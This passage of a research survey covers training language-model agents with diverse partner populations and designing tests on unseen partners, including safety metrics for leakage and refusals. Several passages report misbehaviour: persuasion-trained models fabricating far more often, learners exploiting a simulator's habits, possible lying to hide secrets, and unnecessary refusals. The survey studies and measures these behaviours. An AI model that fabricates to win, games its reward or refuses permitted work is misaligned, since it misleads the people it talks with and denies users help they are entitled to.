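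Each cell stores a team, which is a problem for an experimenter who wants individual partners. One cook may serve every dish only because the other never does. Experimenters should therefore test each prompt with several teammates before adding it to a population. The archive also keeps only the highest-scoring pair in each cell, so it can discard a second strategy that produces the same division of work.

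For the bicycle buyers, the axes could be the opening offer and the most the buyer will pay. An empty cell for a $60 opening offer and a $90 limit would be worth filling, but not one for a $90 offer and a $50 limit, because a buyer who offers $90 is willing to pay more than $50.

The search is slow with language-model players. A Steakhouse game took 150 to 250 model calls in sequence, and all 16 searches together occupied eight GPUs for six to nine days. The same number of tests would take much less computation in the bicycle sale, where a game takes only a few messages.

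### Descriptions turned into rewards or programs

In PLAN-QD, the experimenter chooses the axes. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) leave more of this work to the language model in *LLM-Assisted Semantically Diverse Teammate Generation for Efficient Multi-agent Coordination*. In their method, SemDiv, the model describes a new way of cooperating and writes a reward function for it. Reinforcement learning trains a teammate on that reward. If the teammate passes checks that its behavior is meaningful, new and true to the description, the learner trains with it and the cycle repeats.

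SemDiv's learner keeps specialized policies for different teammates and uses language-based reasoning to choose a policy when it meets an unfamiliar one. Li and colleagues report better coordination than earlier methods in four games with five unfamiliar teammates each, along with behaviors those methods never reached. They conclude that meaningful differences between teammates matter more than differences produced by an algorithm alone. But SemDiv also changes how the learner adapts, so its results can't all be credited to the teammates.

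A teammate can satisfy its reward function without behaving as described. PopGen, which Teiletche and colleagues developed, instead has a language model write the partner as a program. Gemini 3 Flash first uses verbalized sampling to produce more descriptions than needed, and a second request merges them into the best set. The model then writes a program for each description. After several test games, a judge decides whether the play fits the description, and a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, advises on how to fix the program. The cycle allows up to five attempts.

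These programs had higher adherence than partners trained on rewards (0.66 against 0.43), and writing a program took about 8 seconds, compared with 48 minutes to train a partner. The adherence scores depend on an automatic judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which also wrote the programs. Repeated attempts helped much less on new starting positions (57 to 66 percent) than on the ones used to revise the programs (57 to 80 percent).

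Teiletche and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Flash play each description directly, as a persona-prompted partner would. Its play matched the description in only 49 percent of games on average, ranging from 25 percent in a foraging game to 93 percent in a hunting game, where it beat the programs' 74 percent. These results are another reason to check each persona in the game where the learner will meet it.

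### PopGen's results with unfamiliar partners

Teiletche and colleagues compared PopGen with populations made by self-play, Fictitious Co-Play, Maximum Entropy Population-based Training and CoMeDi. Each learner played four unfamiliar partners in each of four games. People specified these test partners without a language model's help, and PopGen never saw the partners' descriptions.

PopGen's learner had the highest average in every game. Its lead was clear in the foraging and hunting games, but in Overcooked and in a game about agreeing on a meeting place, the spread across runs overlapped with CoMeDi's. The individual Overcooked scores show why the average needs care:

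| Test partner | PopGen | CoMeDi | Self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | Maximum Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only loads onions | 36 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 17 |
| Loads onions and starts the pot | 341 | 81 | 242 | 150 | 113 |
| Only fetches dishes and serves | 53 | 141 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Waits for the soup and serves | 53 | 112 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 121 | 86 | 63 | 41 | 34 |

PopGen's lead over CoMeDi came almost entirely from one partner, which loads onions and starts the pot. Without that partner, PopGen's learner averaged 47 and CoMeDi's averaged 88. PopGen did best with each run's lowest-scoring partner, averaging 31.2 compared with CoMeDi's 11.2. But the standard deviation across PopGen's five runs was 44.6, so some of its learners did much worse than 31.2.

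The baselines were also small. Most populations had four partners, and Fictitious Co-Play had 12, compared with 96 in the original study. PopGen and the Maximum Entropy baseline both had the learner practice more often with partners it did badly with. With four partners, the learner met the hardest in 40 percent of episodes and the easiest in 10 percent. This schedule could account for some of PopGen's lead over the self-play population.

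The learners were small recurrent networks trained from scratch, and each test partner was a script with one fixed habit. A language model has already learned a good deal about dividing work in a kitchen, so it may gain less from such a population. It will also have to work with partners that talk, change their plans and misunderstand. Hayler and colleagues found that code agents coordinated worse than text agents across a range of tasks, so training with coded partners may be a poor substitute for training with language models. Where conversation matters, a program can determine the partner's strategy while a language model writes its messages.

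### How many partners are enough

PopGen's clearest evidence on population size comes from Overcooked. Every training pool had eight places, filled with copies of one, two, three, four, six or eight distinct partners, so the learner had the same amount of practice each time. The learner's worst score with an unfamiliar partner was about zero after training with one or two distinct partners and rose to as much as 39 on average with three or more. Adding the fourth partner raised the average score across all test partners by 34 percent, and further partners added little.

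Four partners is probably not the right number for every task. This kitchen has only a few jobs, and the test partners differ in which of those jobs they do. Once the population includes, for each job, a partner who leaves it undone, adding another partner helps little. A negotiation with several issues, hidden budgets and possible lies will have more kinds of partner.

The number of candidates also matters, because several may behave the same way. In the meeting-place game, two agents have to choose the same one of four landmarks. Teiletche and colleagues found that four self-play agents covered 2.8 landmarks on average, and in one run all four chose the same one. Four agents picking at random would cover 2.7 landmarks on average and would cover every landmark only 9 percent of the time. Covering every landmark at random would take 8.3 agents on average. Agents trained from different random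 seeds did about as well as chance here, so training more of them would eventually have filled the gaps.

Rare behaviors take longer to find. If one candidate in 24 shows a behavior, about 36 percent of random batches of 24 will contain no example of it. The number of groups with a single member, divided by the number of candidates, is a rough estimate of the chance that the next candidate will start a new group. For the 24 buyers this is 1/24, or about 4 percent. The estimate treats candidates as independent draws from the same source, so it doesn't cover behaviors that the chosen models and prompts never produce.

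### Variety and plausibility

Asking for more variety tends to make the partners stranger. Teiletche and colleagues measured this by generating sets of 30 descriptions and having Gemini 3 Pro grade their quality out of 15. Asking for each description separately gave the highest quality, 14.45, but an embedding diversity of only 0.446. Verbalized sampling raised diversity to 0.726 and lowered quality to 12.03. PopGen also generates surplus descriptions and merges them, which raised quality to 12.74 and left diversity nearly unchanged at 0.728.

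Generating descriptions one after another, as SemDiv does, gave higher quality but less variety than PopGen. Teiletche and colleagues suggest that earlier descriptions in a conversation anchor later ones. With a stronger generator, verbalized sampling over several turns became even less varied, while PopGen's version improved in both quality and variety.

Diversity fell from 0.696 to 0.678 when the generator produced four times as many descriptions as needed instead of twice as many. Teiletche and colleagues suspect that the model, with more descriptions to choose from, removed unusual behaviors and kept safe ones. The difference is small, but the concern is reasonable for a post-trained model that already favors typical answers.

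The grading scale could add to this, because it gives 5 points for realism to a common way of playing and 3 to a style that perhaps one player in 10,000 would adopt. An experimenter who keeps the highest-scoring descriptions will therefore lose rare but possible partners first. It would be safer to use realism as a minimum standard, removing behaviors that break the rules or make no sense for anyone, and then choose for variety among the rest.

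For a safety population, the best hostile partners have a believable goal and know only what a real attacker could know. A buyer haggling over a bicycle who falsely claims to have found the same one elsewhere for $50 is more useful than one who claims to be the king of France and demands it for free.

### Behaviors that nobody listed

It is uncertain whether a collapsed model can suggest behaviors that its users have not thought of. A model can usually list many more answers than it gives when asked for one at a time, so a list is likely to contain something that a user missed. PopGen also produced useful partners without seeing the test partners. But those test partners had roles, such as fetching only onions, that anyone who had read the rules could have named.

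PopGen compares its method with SimpleStrat, which asks the model how players could differ and then requests behaviors for random combinations of those differences. SimpleStrat's diversity was only 0.532, well below PopGen's. PopGen attributes the low score to the difficulty of finding meaningful axes of difference in a game. PLAN-QD avoids this problem by having a person name the axes, but if that person doesn't think of deception, for example, the archive will have no empty cell to show that deception is missing.

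Comparing lists from two model families can understate how many strategies are missing. Suppose each family lists ten strategies and eight appear on both lists. If the lists were independent, a standard estimate would put the total at 10 × 10 ÷ 8, or 12.5, and the two lists would already contain 12 of them. But families often produce similar lists, so the overlap may only mean that both leave out the same strategies.

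A better test is to hide a behavior the experimenter already knows. For example, the experimenter could remove the four buyers who will pay $90, keep all mention of them out of the prompts, and check whether the search finds such a buyer again. Repeating this with each group gives a rough recovery rate, though it will overestimate recovery of behaviors less obvious than the hidden ones.

Sources outside the model are likely to help more. Transcripts of real negotiations, reports of past fraud and random legal play can reveal moves that no list contained. The experimenter can turn each move into a matched history, check whether any current partner makes it, and add a new axis to the archive if none does.

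## Training with the population and testing on unseen partners

Few experiments have tested whether training with a partner population helps language models with unfamiliar partners, and their results differ on how much variety the population needs.

### What goes wrong with one simulator

Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*, give the fullest account of simulator collapse. They trace it to mode collapse in the single model that usually plays the person. The learner finds a narrow strategy that exploits this model's usual reaction but works poorly with other simulators and real users.

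Suppose a model playing a potential donor asks how a charity spends its money in 95 percent of conversations, and says it is short of cash in the rest. A learner could recite a prepared answer about spending, which wins over every donor who asks about it and none of the others. Or it could start by asking what worries the donor, which wins over 80 percent of each kind. Reciting succeeds in 95 percent of training conversations, so training favors it. If real donors are evenly split between the two kinds, reciting succeeds half the time.

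Reciting earns more as long as over 80 percent of the simulated donors ask about spending. Lowering that share from 95 to 75 percent would therefore be enough to teach the better strategy instead, even if the simulator still didn't match real people.

Yu and colleagues tested two ways to prevent the collapse. The first applies verbalized sampling to the simulator, so that the same frozen model gives a wider range of replies. The second, co-training, updates a population of simulators along with the learner. They used three benchmarks with long interactions: Persuasion for Good, where the learner asks for charitable donations; the customer service tasks of τ²-Bench; and CooperBench, where coding agents work together.

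Verbalized sampling raised success in held-out tests by up to 9 percent over ordinary training with one simulator, and co-training raised it by up to 14 percent. Typical gains were probably smaller, since these are the best cases. Yu and colleagues report a similar gain in a study with people, which is valuable evidence because a held-out model may share the training simulator's patterns of behavior, as models in the same family often do. Both methods also kept the learner's behavior varied, while training with one simulator narrowed it.

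An experimenter with fixed weights can use only the first method. The gap between 9 and 14 percent gives a rough idea of how much improvement is lost by keeping the partners fixed, but the two figures may come from different benchmarks, and co-training adds more simulators as well as updating them. Comparing a frozen population with a co-trained one of the same size would isolate the effect of the updates.

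Co-training requires access to every simulator's weights, and simulators that train alongside the learner could develop private conventions with it or stop behaving like people. Yu and colleagues have released their co-training software, SCOPE.

Small experiments can miss simulator collapse or seem to show it by chance. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes two copies of Qwen3.5-4B that trained on τ²-Bench's shop tasks, one with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as the customer and the other with gpt-oss-120b. After four passes through the training tasks, each copy did better than the other with the customer it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 percentage points. After eight passes, the copy trained with the larger customer was 3 points ahead with the smaller one, and the two were tied with the larger. The test had only 34 tasks, so one task was worth 2.9 points, and each copy trained only once.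 The paper rightly claims no stable advantage for either customer.

Some learners also transfer well without a population. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) reports that a persuasion learner transferred to models not used in its training. The learner was rewarded for changing the simulated person's beliefs during the conversation, which may make it less dependent on phrases that happen to produce a final yes. Phan and colleagues trained their learner with a single frozen simulator, and it still beat its rival when tested with nine simulators not used in its training.

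### A case where one opponent was enough

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, provide the clearest counterexample, and it concerns a safety behavior. They trained small models to act for a user without revealing private facts that would help the other side, such as the user's budget. The opponent was a fixed model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Each training example worked like this:

1. The learner read the user's request, which included private facts, and an opening message from the other side.
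2. It wrote one reply.
3. The opponent, which could not see the private facts, listed any it could infer from the reply and wrote its own next message.
4. A separate model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored how well the reply served the user's task (utility, *U*) and how much it gave away (leakage, *L*).

Each private fact has a weight *w* from 1 to 3 for how damaging it would be. The judge gives it a score *s* from 0, for a hidden fact, to 1, for a fully exposed one. Leakage and the reward are then

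$$L=\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad R=U-0.5\,L.$$

If a reply exposes a budget with weight 3 and hides a moving date with weight 1, leakage is 0.75 and the reward falls by 0.375.

Huang and colleagues then tested two learners with Claude Haiku 4.5, a partner neither had trained with. The table gives leakage and utility in percent, before and after training.

| Learner | Opponent in the test | Leakage | Utility |
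|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen, as in training | 57.7 → 14.3 | 52.5 → 58.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Claude, unseen | 54.1 → 16.6 | 52.5 → 55.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen, as in training | 37.0 → 3.7 | 58.1 → 60.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Claude, unseen | 33.5 → 6.0 | 58.2 → 62.3 |

With Claude, Qwen3-4B kept 86.5 percent of its reduction in leakage and Llama kept 82.5 percent. The utility gains were less consistent. Qwen3-4B's gain fell from 6.4 to 3.2 points, while Llama's roughly doubled.

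The task could explain much of the difference from Yu and colleagues' results. A reply that leaves out the budget hides it from every opponent, so the best reply barely depends on the opponent. In persuasion, by contrast, an argument that convinces one person may annoy another, and training with only one kind of person gives a learner no incentive to identify which kind it is facing.

The training setup probably helped too. Huang and colleagues scored each reply separately, so the opponent's habits couldn't shape a long exchange. Much of the variety came from the data, which had 5,337 examples covering 27 kinds of situation and six opponent tactics. The program also rotated the opponent's temperature among four values, which may have helped in the same way as the noisier customer in the LOGIGEN experiment. A separate model gave the scores, so the learner couldn't earn a reward just by pleasing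 the opponent.

Some of these features also make the test easier than it sounds. The openings came from the same benchmark in both cases, so changing the opponent mainly changed which model did the guessing. An opponent that asks ten questions and combines small clues would be a harder test. On PrincipalBench, a separate benchmark with 108 cases, Qwen3-4B's leak rate fell only from 12.0 to 10.2 percent, a difference of two cases. Its other failures fell much more. Unnecessary refusals, for example, went from 41.7 to 11.1 percent.

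The choice of opponent still made a large difference. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with Claude Haiku 4.5 and tested it with the Qwen opponent. Leakage was 37.3 percent, compared with an average of 19.0 percent for three runs trained with Qwen. The researchers suggest that Claude provided a less informative training signal, but the learner may also have adapted to Claude, which would be simulator collapse. Testing the Claude-trained learner with Claude as well would help separate these explanations, because low leakage there would mean that the training had worked but had not transferred to the Qwen opponent.

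A partner population is most likely to be worth the effort when the best reply depends on the partner. If one safe reply works with everyone, a single good opponent and varied situations may be enough.

### Opponent pools in competition

In2AI, a team in the *MINDGAMES* competition, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B for Colonel Blotto, the prisoner's dilemma and Codenames. It trained the model against a deliberately varied pool of other models instead of copies of itself. In the first phase, every opponent was gpt-oss-120b, with system prompts that told it to be aggressive, cooperative, unpredictable or analytical. This let the learner pick up the rules and basic strategies before it faced stronger players. The second phase added GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Qwen3-235B, and sampled the expensive models less often. The earlier opponents stayed in the pool so that the learner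 would not forget how to play against them.

In2AI came first in both divisions for these games. Its rating in the small-model division was 34.2, compared with 26.8 for the runner-up. In the open division, the same 8-billion-parameter model scored 38.0 and beat a prompted GPT-5 agent, which scored 37.1.

RLGaming, third in the small-model division, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to imitate games from rule-based players, agents trained by reinforcement learning, and several GPT models. Despite these varied sources, its Colonel Blotto play narrowed to countering particular troop allocations, and its prisoner's dilemma agents tended to defect every time. Imitation may be part of the reason, because a model trained to copy recorded moves gets no feedback on how they would work against other opponents. Some of the rule-based players were also designed to defect, so the training games included that strategy.

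A third team, Odyssean, used opponents from different stages of training and randomized their instructions. The team described a trade-off in which training against one opponent led to overfitting and training against several was unstable.

The competition can't isolate how much In2AI's opponent pool contributed to its success, because In2AI and RLGaming differed in base model, training method and data as well as in opponents. In2AI also assigned credit for delayed results, left out moves with no observable outcome, and tuned its sampling settings for each game. The teams don't report a run that changed only the opponents, or a check that In2AI's four prompts produced different play. The open division isn't a clean test with unseen opponents either, because In2AI had trained with GPT-5 and two of its main rivals submitted GPT-5 agents.

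In *GIFT*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the games instead. They trained Qwen2.5 models on math problems, simple matrix games, tic-tac-toe and a social game called Who's the Spy, with Qwen3-14B playing the opponents. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 57.4 percent on four tests of general ability, up from 53.4 before training. They report an average of 42.0 for training on math alone, but the four scores they list for that run average 52.5, so adding the games raised the average by about 5 points, not 15. These results suggest that a learner can gain broader skills from playing several games with one opponent model, but the tests didn't measure how it would treat an unfamiliar opponent.

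### Drawing partners during training

Sampling hard partners more often can keep the learner from neglecting them, but a low score doesn't always mean the learner has more to learn. Even a learner that bargains well when selling a bicycle will earn less from a buyer who will pay at most $50 than from one who will pay $90. A learner also scores nothing with a partner that sabotages every game, however well the learner plays.

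It is better to measure the shortfall *d*<sub>i</sub>, which is the best score any known policy gets with partner *i* minus the learner's current score. The simple test policies used to group the partners provide a first estimate of the best score. One possible rule is to draw partner *i* with probability

$$p_i=\frac{\varepsilon}{n}+(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j},$$

where ε is the share of episodes divided equally among all *n* partners. Suppose three buyers will pay up to $50, $70 and $90, and the learner asks everyone for $70. The shortfalls are $50, $0 and $20. With ε at 0.3, the program draws the buyers in 60, 10 and 30 percent of episodes. A saboteur has a shortfall of zero, so it gets only its equal share of the 30 percent.

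The rule works well if the learner can tell the buyers apart. If it can't, the extra games with the $50 buyer teach it to ask everyone for $50. The $90 buyer then has the largest shortfall, the program draws that buyer more often, and the best single price goes back to $70. Averaging the draw probabilities over many updates reduces these swings.

Mixing partners within one update can also mislead the learner. A common method for language models has the learner attempt the same task several times and scores each attempt relative to the others:

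$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose the learner asks for $70 in eight negotiations. The four with the $50 buyer earn nothing and score −1, and the four with the $90 buyer earn $70 and score +1. The learner asked for the same price every time, so the update can only reinforce whatever wording it happened to use with the $90 buyer. Giving all eight attempts the same partner avoids this. Huang and colleagues used one opponent temperature for each group of attempts, and In2AI compared moves only with others from the same game. Odyssean's unstable training may have had a similar cause.

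The learner learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward, as in Mao and Perrault's Cleanup games, so Huang and colleagues drop such groups. A partner with which the learner always fails is therefore useless at first, even if it will be important later. This is a good reason to introduce partners in order of skill, as In2AI did. The experimenter can add a partner once the learner succeeds with it in, say, one attempt in ten, and keep the easier partners in the pool but sample them less often.

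The reward also needs tuning before more partners can help. In one of Huang and colleagues' comparisons, raising the leakage penalty from 0.25 to 0.5 cut Qwen3-4B's leakage from 49.8 to 25.8 percent. This difference is larger than that between training with Claude and training with Qwen.

### Controls with one partner

Training with a population should be compared with training with one partner for the same total number of episodes and updates. If the learner plays 2,000 episodes with each of five partners, the control should play 10,000 with one. PopGen's experiment on population size kept practice equal in this way.

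The experimenter also has to choose the control's partner. In *Loyal Agents*, training with Qwen led to about half as much leakage as training with Claude. A population containing both could beat a Claude-only control simply because it includes Qwen, the better training partner. The safest approach is to run a separate control with each partner and compare population training with the best control as well as the average. If that is impractical, a short trial can identify the two or three strongest candidates.

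Four kinds of run would separate the effects that Yu and colleagues' two methods combine:

| Partners in training | What the comparison with the row above measures |
|---|---|
| One frozen model with ordinary sampling | Starting point |
| The same model with verbalized sampling | More variety from the same weights |
| Several frozen models with verbalized sampling | Variety between models |
| The same models, updated during training | What fixed weights leave unrealized |

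Each row needs several runs. Leakage for Qwen3-4B had a standard deviation of 5.25 points across Huang and colleagues' three runs with identical settings, so a 5-point difference between two single runs would mean little.

### Designing the test

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which entrants developed agents on public scenarios, including haggling and organizing a labor action. The organizers then scored the agents on scenarios and with co-players that the entrants had not seen. Some co-players were naively generous, others were stubborn, and others cooperated only if the rest did.

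The contest tested each agent in two ways. As a visitor, a single agent joined a group of strangers and had to notice how they cooperated. As residents, copies of the agent made up most of the group, with a few outsiders who might not cooperate. An agent that goes along with everyone could do well as a visitor but let outsiders exploit its group as a resident. Finally, the five best agents played one another.

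Agents had moderate success in negotiation but struggled to persuade others or enforce norms. Entrants supplied only the software around the language model. This kept the contest fair, but it means the final round compared software more than model families.

The main test of a learner trained with a partner population uses the model family reserved at the start, but it also helps to hold out a strategy. Testing with a known strategy played by a new family shows whether the learner depends on a model's style, and testing with a new strategy played by a known family shows whether it can handle different behavior. If the only test changes both family and strategy, it is unclear which one caused a failure.

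The judge can also give inflated scores to a learner that has adapted to it. Huang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to give rewards and DeepSeek-V4-Pro to score the test, and the two models may have similar biases. When they rescored the test with Claude Haiku 4.5, the absolute scores shifted but the ranking of models stayed the same.

Each test partner must be able to play its assigned role. When Phan and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 to play someone open to persuasion, it refused on all 672 turns. The program replaced each refusal with a fixed sentence and gave no reward, so every learner scored zero. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted the same prompt. A trial with an untrained model will reveal such refusals before the real test. The experimenter should decide in advance what would justify dropping a partner, since it is tempting to find fault with any partner with which the learner scores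 poorly.

The experimenter should report the score with each partner, including the worst. But the lowest of several noisy scores usually underestimates the true success rate with that partner. Suppose a learner's true success rate is 80 percent with each of five partners, and it plays 50 episodes with each. The lowest score will average about 73 percent by chance alone. A fresh set of episodes with the apparent worst partner gives a fairer estimate.

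### Measuring safety separately

A learner can improve its task score by misbehaving. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models by rewarding them only for changing another model's beliefs. Fabrications per game more than quadrupled, and the models used over 25 percent more kinds of misaligned strategy. The best compromise combined advice on honest persuasion with penalties for misconduct. A varied population would not remove the incentive to fabricate, and would strengthen it if fabrication works on most partners.

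A combined score can also hide a drop in utility. In one of Huang and colleagues' comparisons, training on stories raised a model's combined score for utility and leakage while lowering its utility. Its replies may have leaked less only because they contained less, just as a learner that refused every request would leak nothing.

The test should therefore report task success, safety violations and unnecessary refusals separately for each partner. It should also check for misconduct that the reward doesn't measure. Because a learner might protect a secret by lying, Huang and colleagues checked 500 replies from each model for false or misleading statements. They found them in at most 3.1 percent of replies, with similar rates before and after training.

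### What a clean record can prove

Even a test with no violations leaves room for a high failure rate. If a learner violates a rule with probability *p* in each episode, the chance of seeing no violation in *n* independent episodes is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. The largest rate compatible with a clean record at 95 percent confidence makes this chance equal to 5 percent:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

With 100 clean episodes, the limit is 2.95 percent, and it applies only to the partner tested. More clean episodes with that partner would lower the limit but would not show how the learner treats other partners.

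To say something about new partners, the experimenter has to count partners instead of episodes. Suppose the learner meets five partners drawn independently from the kind it will face in use, and fails with none of them. The same formula with *n* = 5 gives a limit of 45 percent, so nearly half of all such partners could still cause a failure. The limit falls slowly as the number of partners grows:

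| Independently drawn partners, none failing | Largest share of failing partners, 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

If an agent commits no violations in 500 episodes, 100 with each of five partners, the upper bound on its average violation rate across those five is about 0.6 percent. The upper bound on the share of failing partners is still 45 percent. For the same reason, the frozen opponents that *MINDGAMES* released for later testing give limited evidence about new partners. An agent plays 102 games in Colonel Blotto, the prisoner's dilemma and Codenames, but the reference agents come from only three teams.

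These limits also assume that the experimenter recognizes a failing partner. If the learner violates the rule in 1 percent of episodes with a partner, the experimenter has a 37 percent chance of seeing no violation in 100 episodes. Defining a failing partner by a violation rate high enough for the test to detect, such as 3 percent, helps with this problem.

The limits in the table assume that episodes and partners are independent, which is a strong assumption. If a partner says nearly the same thing every time, 100 episodes with it may provide little more information than one. Twenty personas on one model are not independent partners, and neither are five models trained on one another's outputs. In these cases the true limits are higher than those in the table. There may also be no well-defined source to draw partners from, because nobody knows which agents a deployed learner will meet.

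Partners chosen to be difficult are not random draws either, so even if the learner never fails with them, that doesn't support this kind of limit on its failure rate. They are still worth including because they can expose failures that random partners would rarely reveal. The experimenter can use one set of partners, drawn as randomly as possible, to estimate how often the learner fails, and a second set of deliberate attackers to look for its worst failures.
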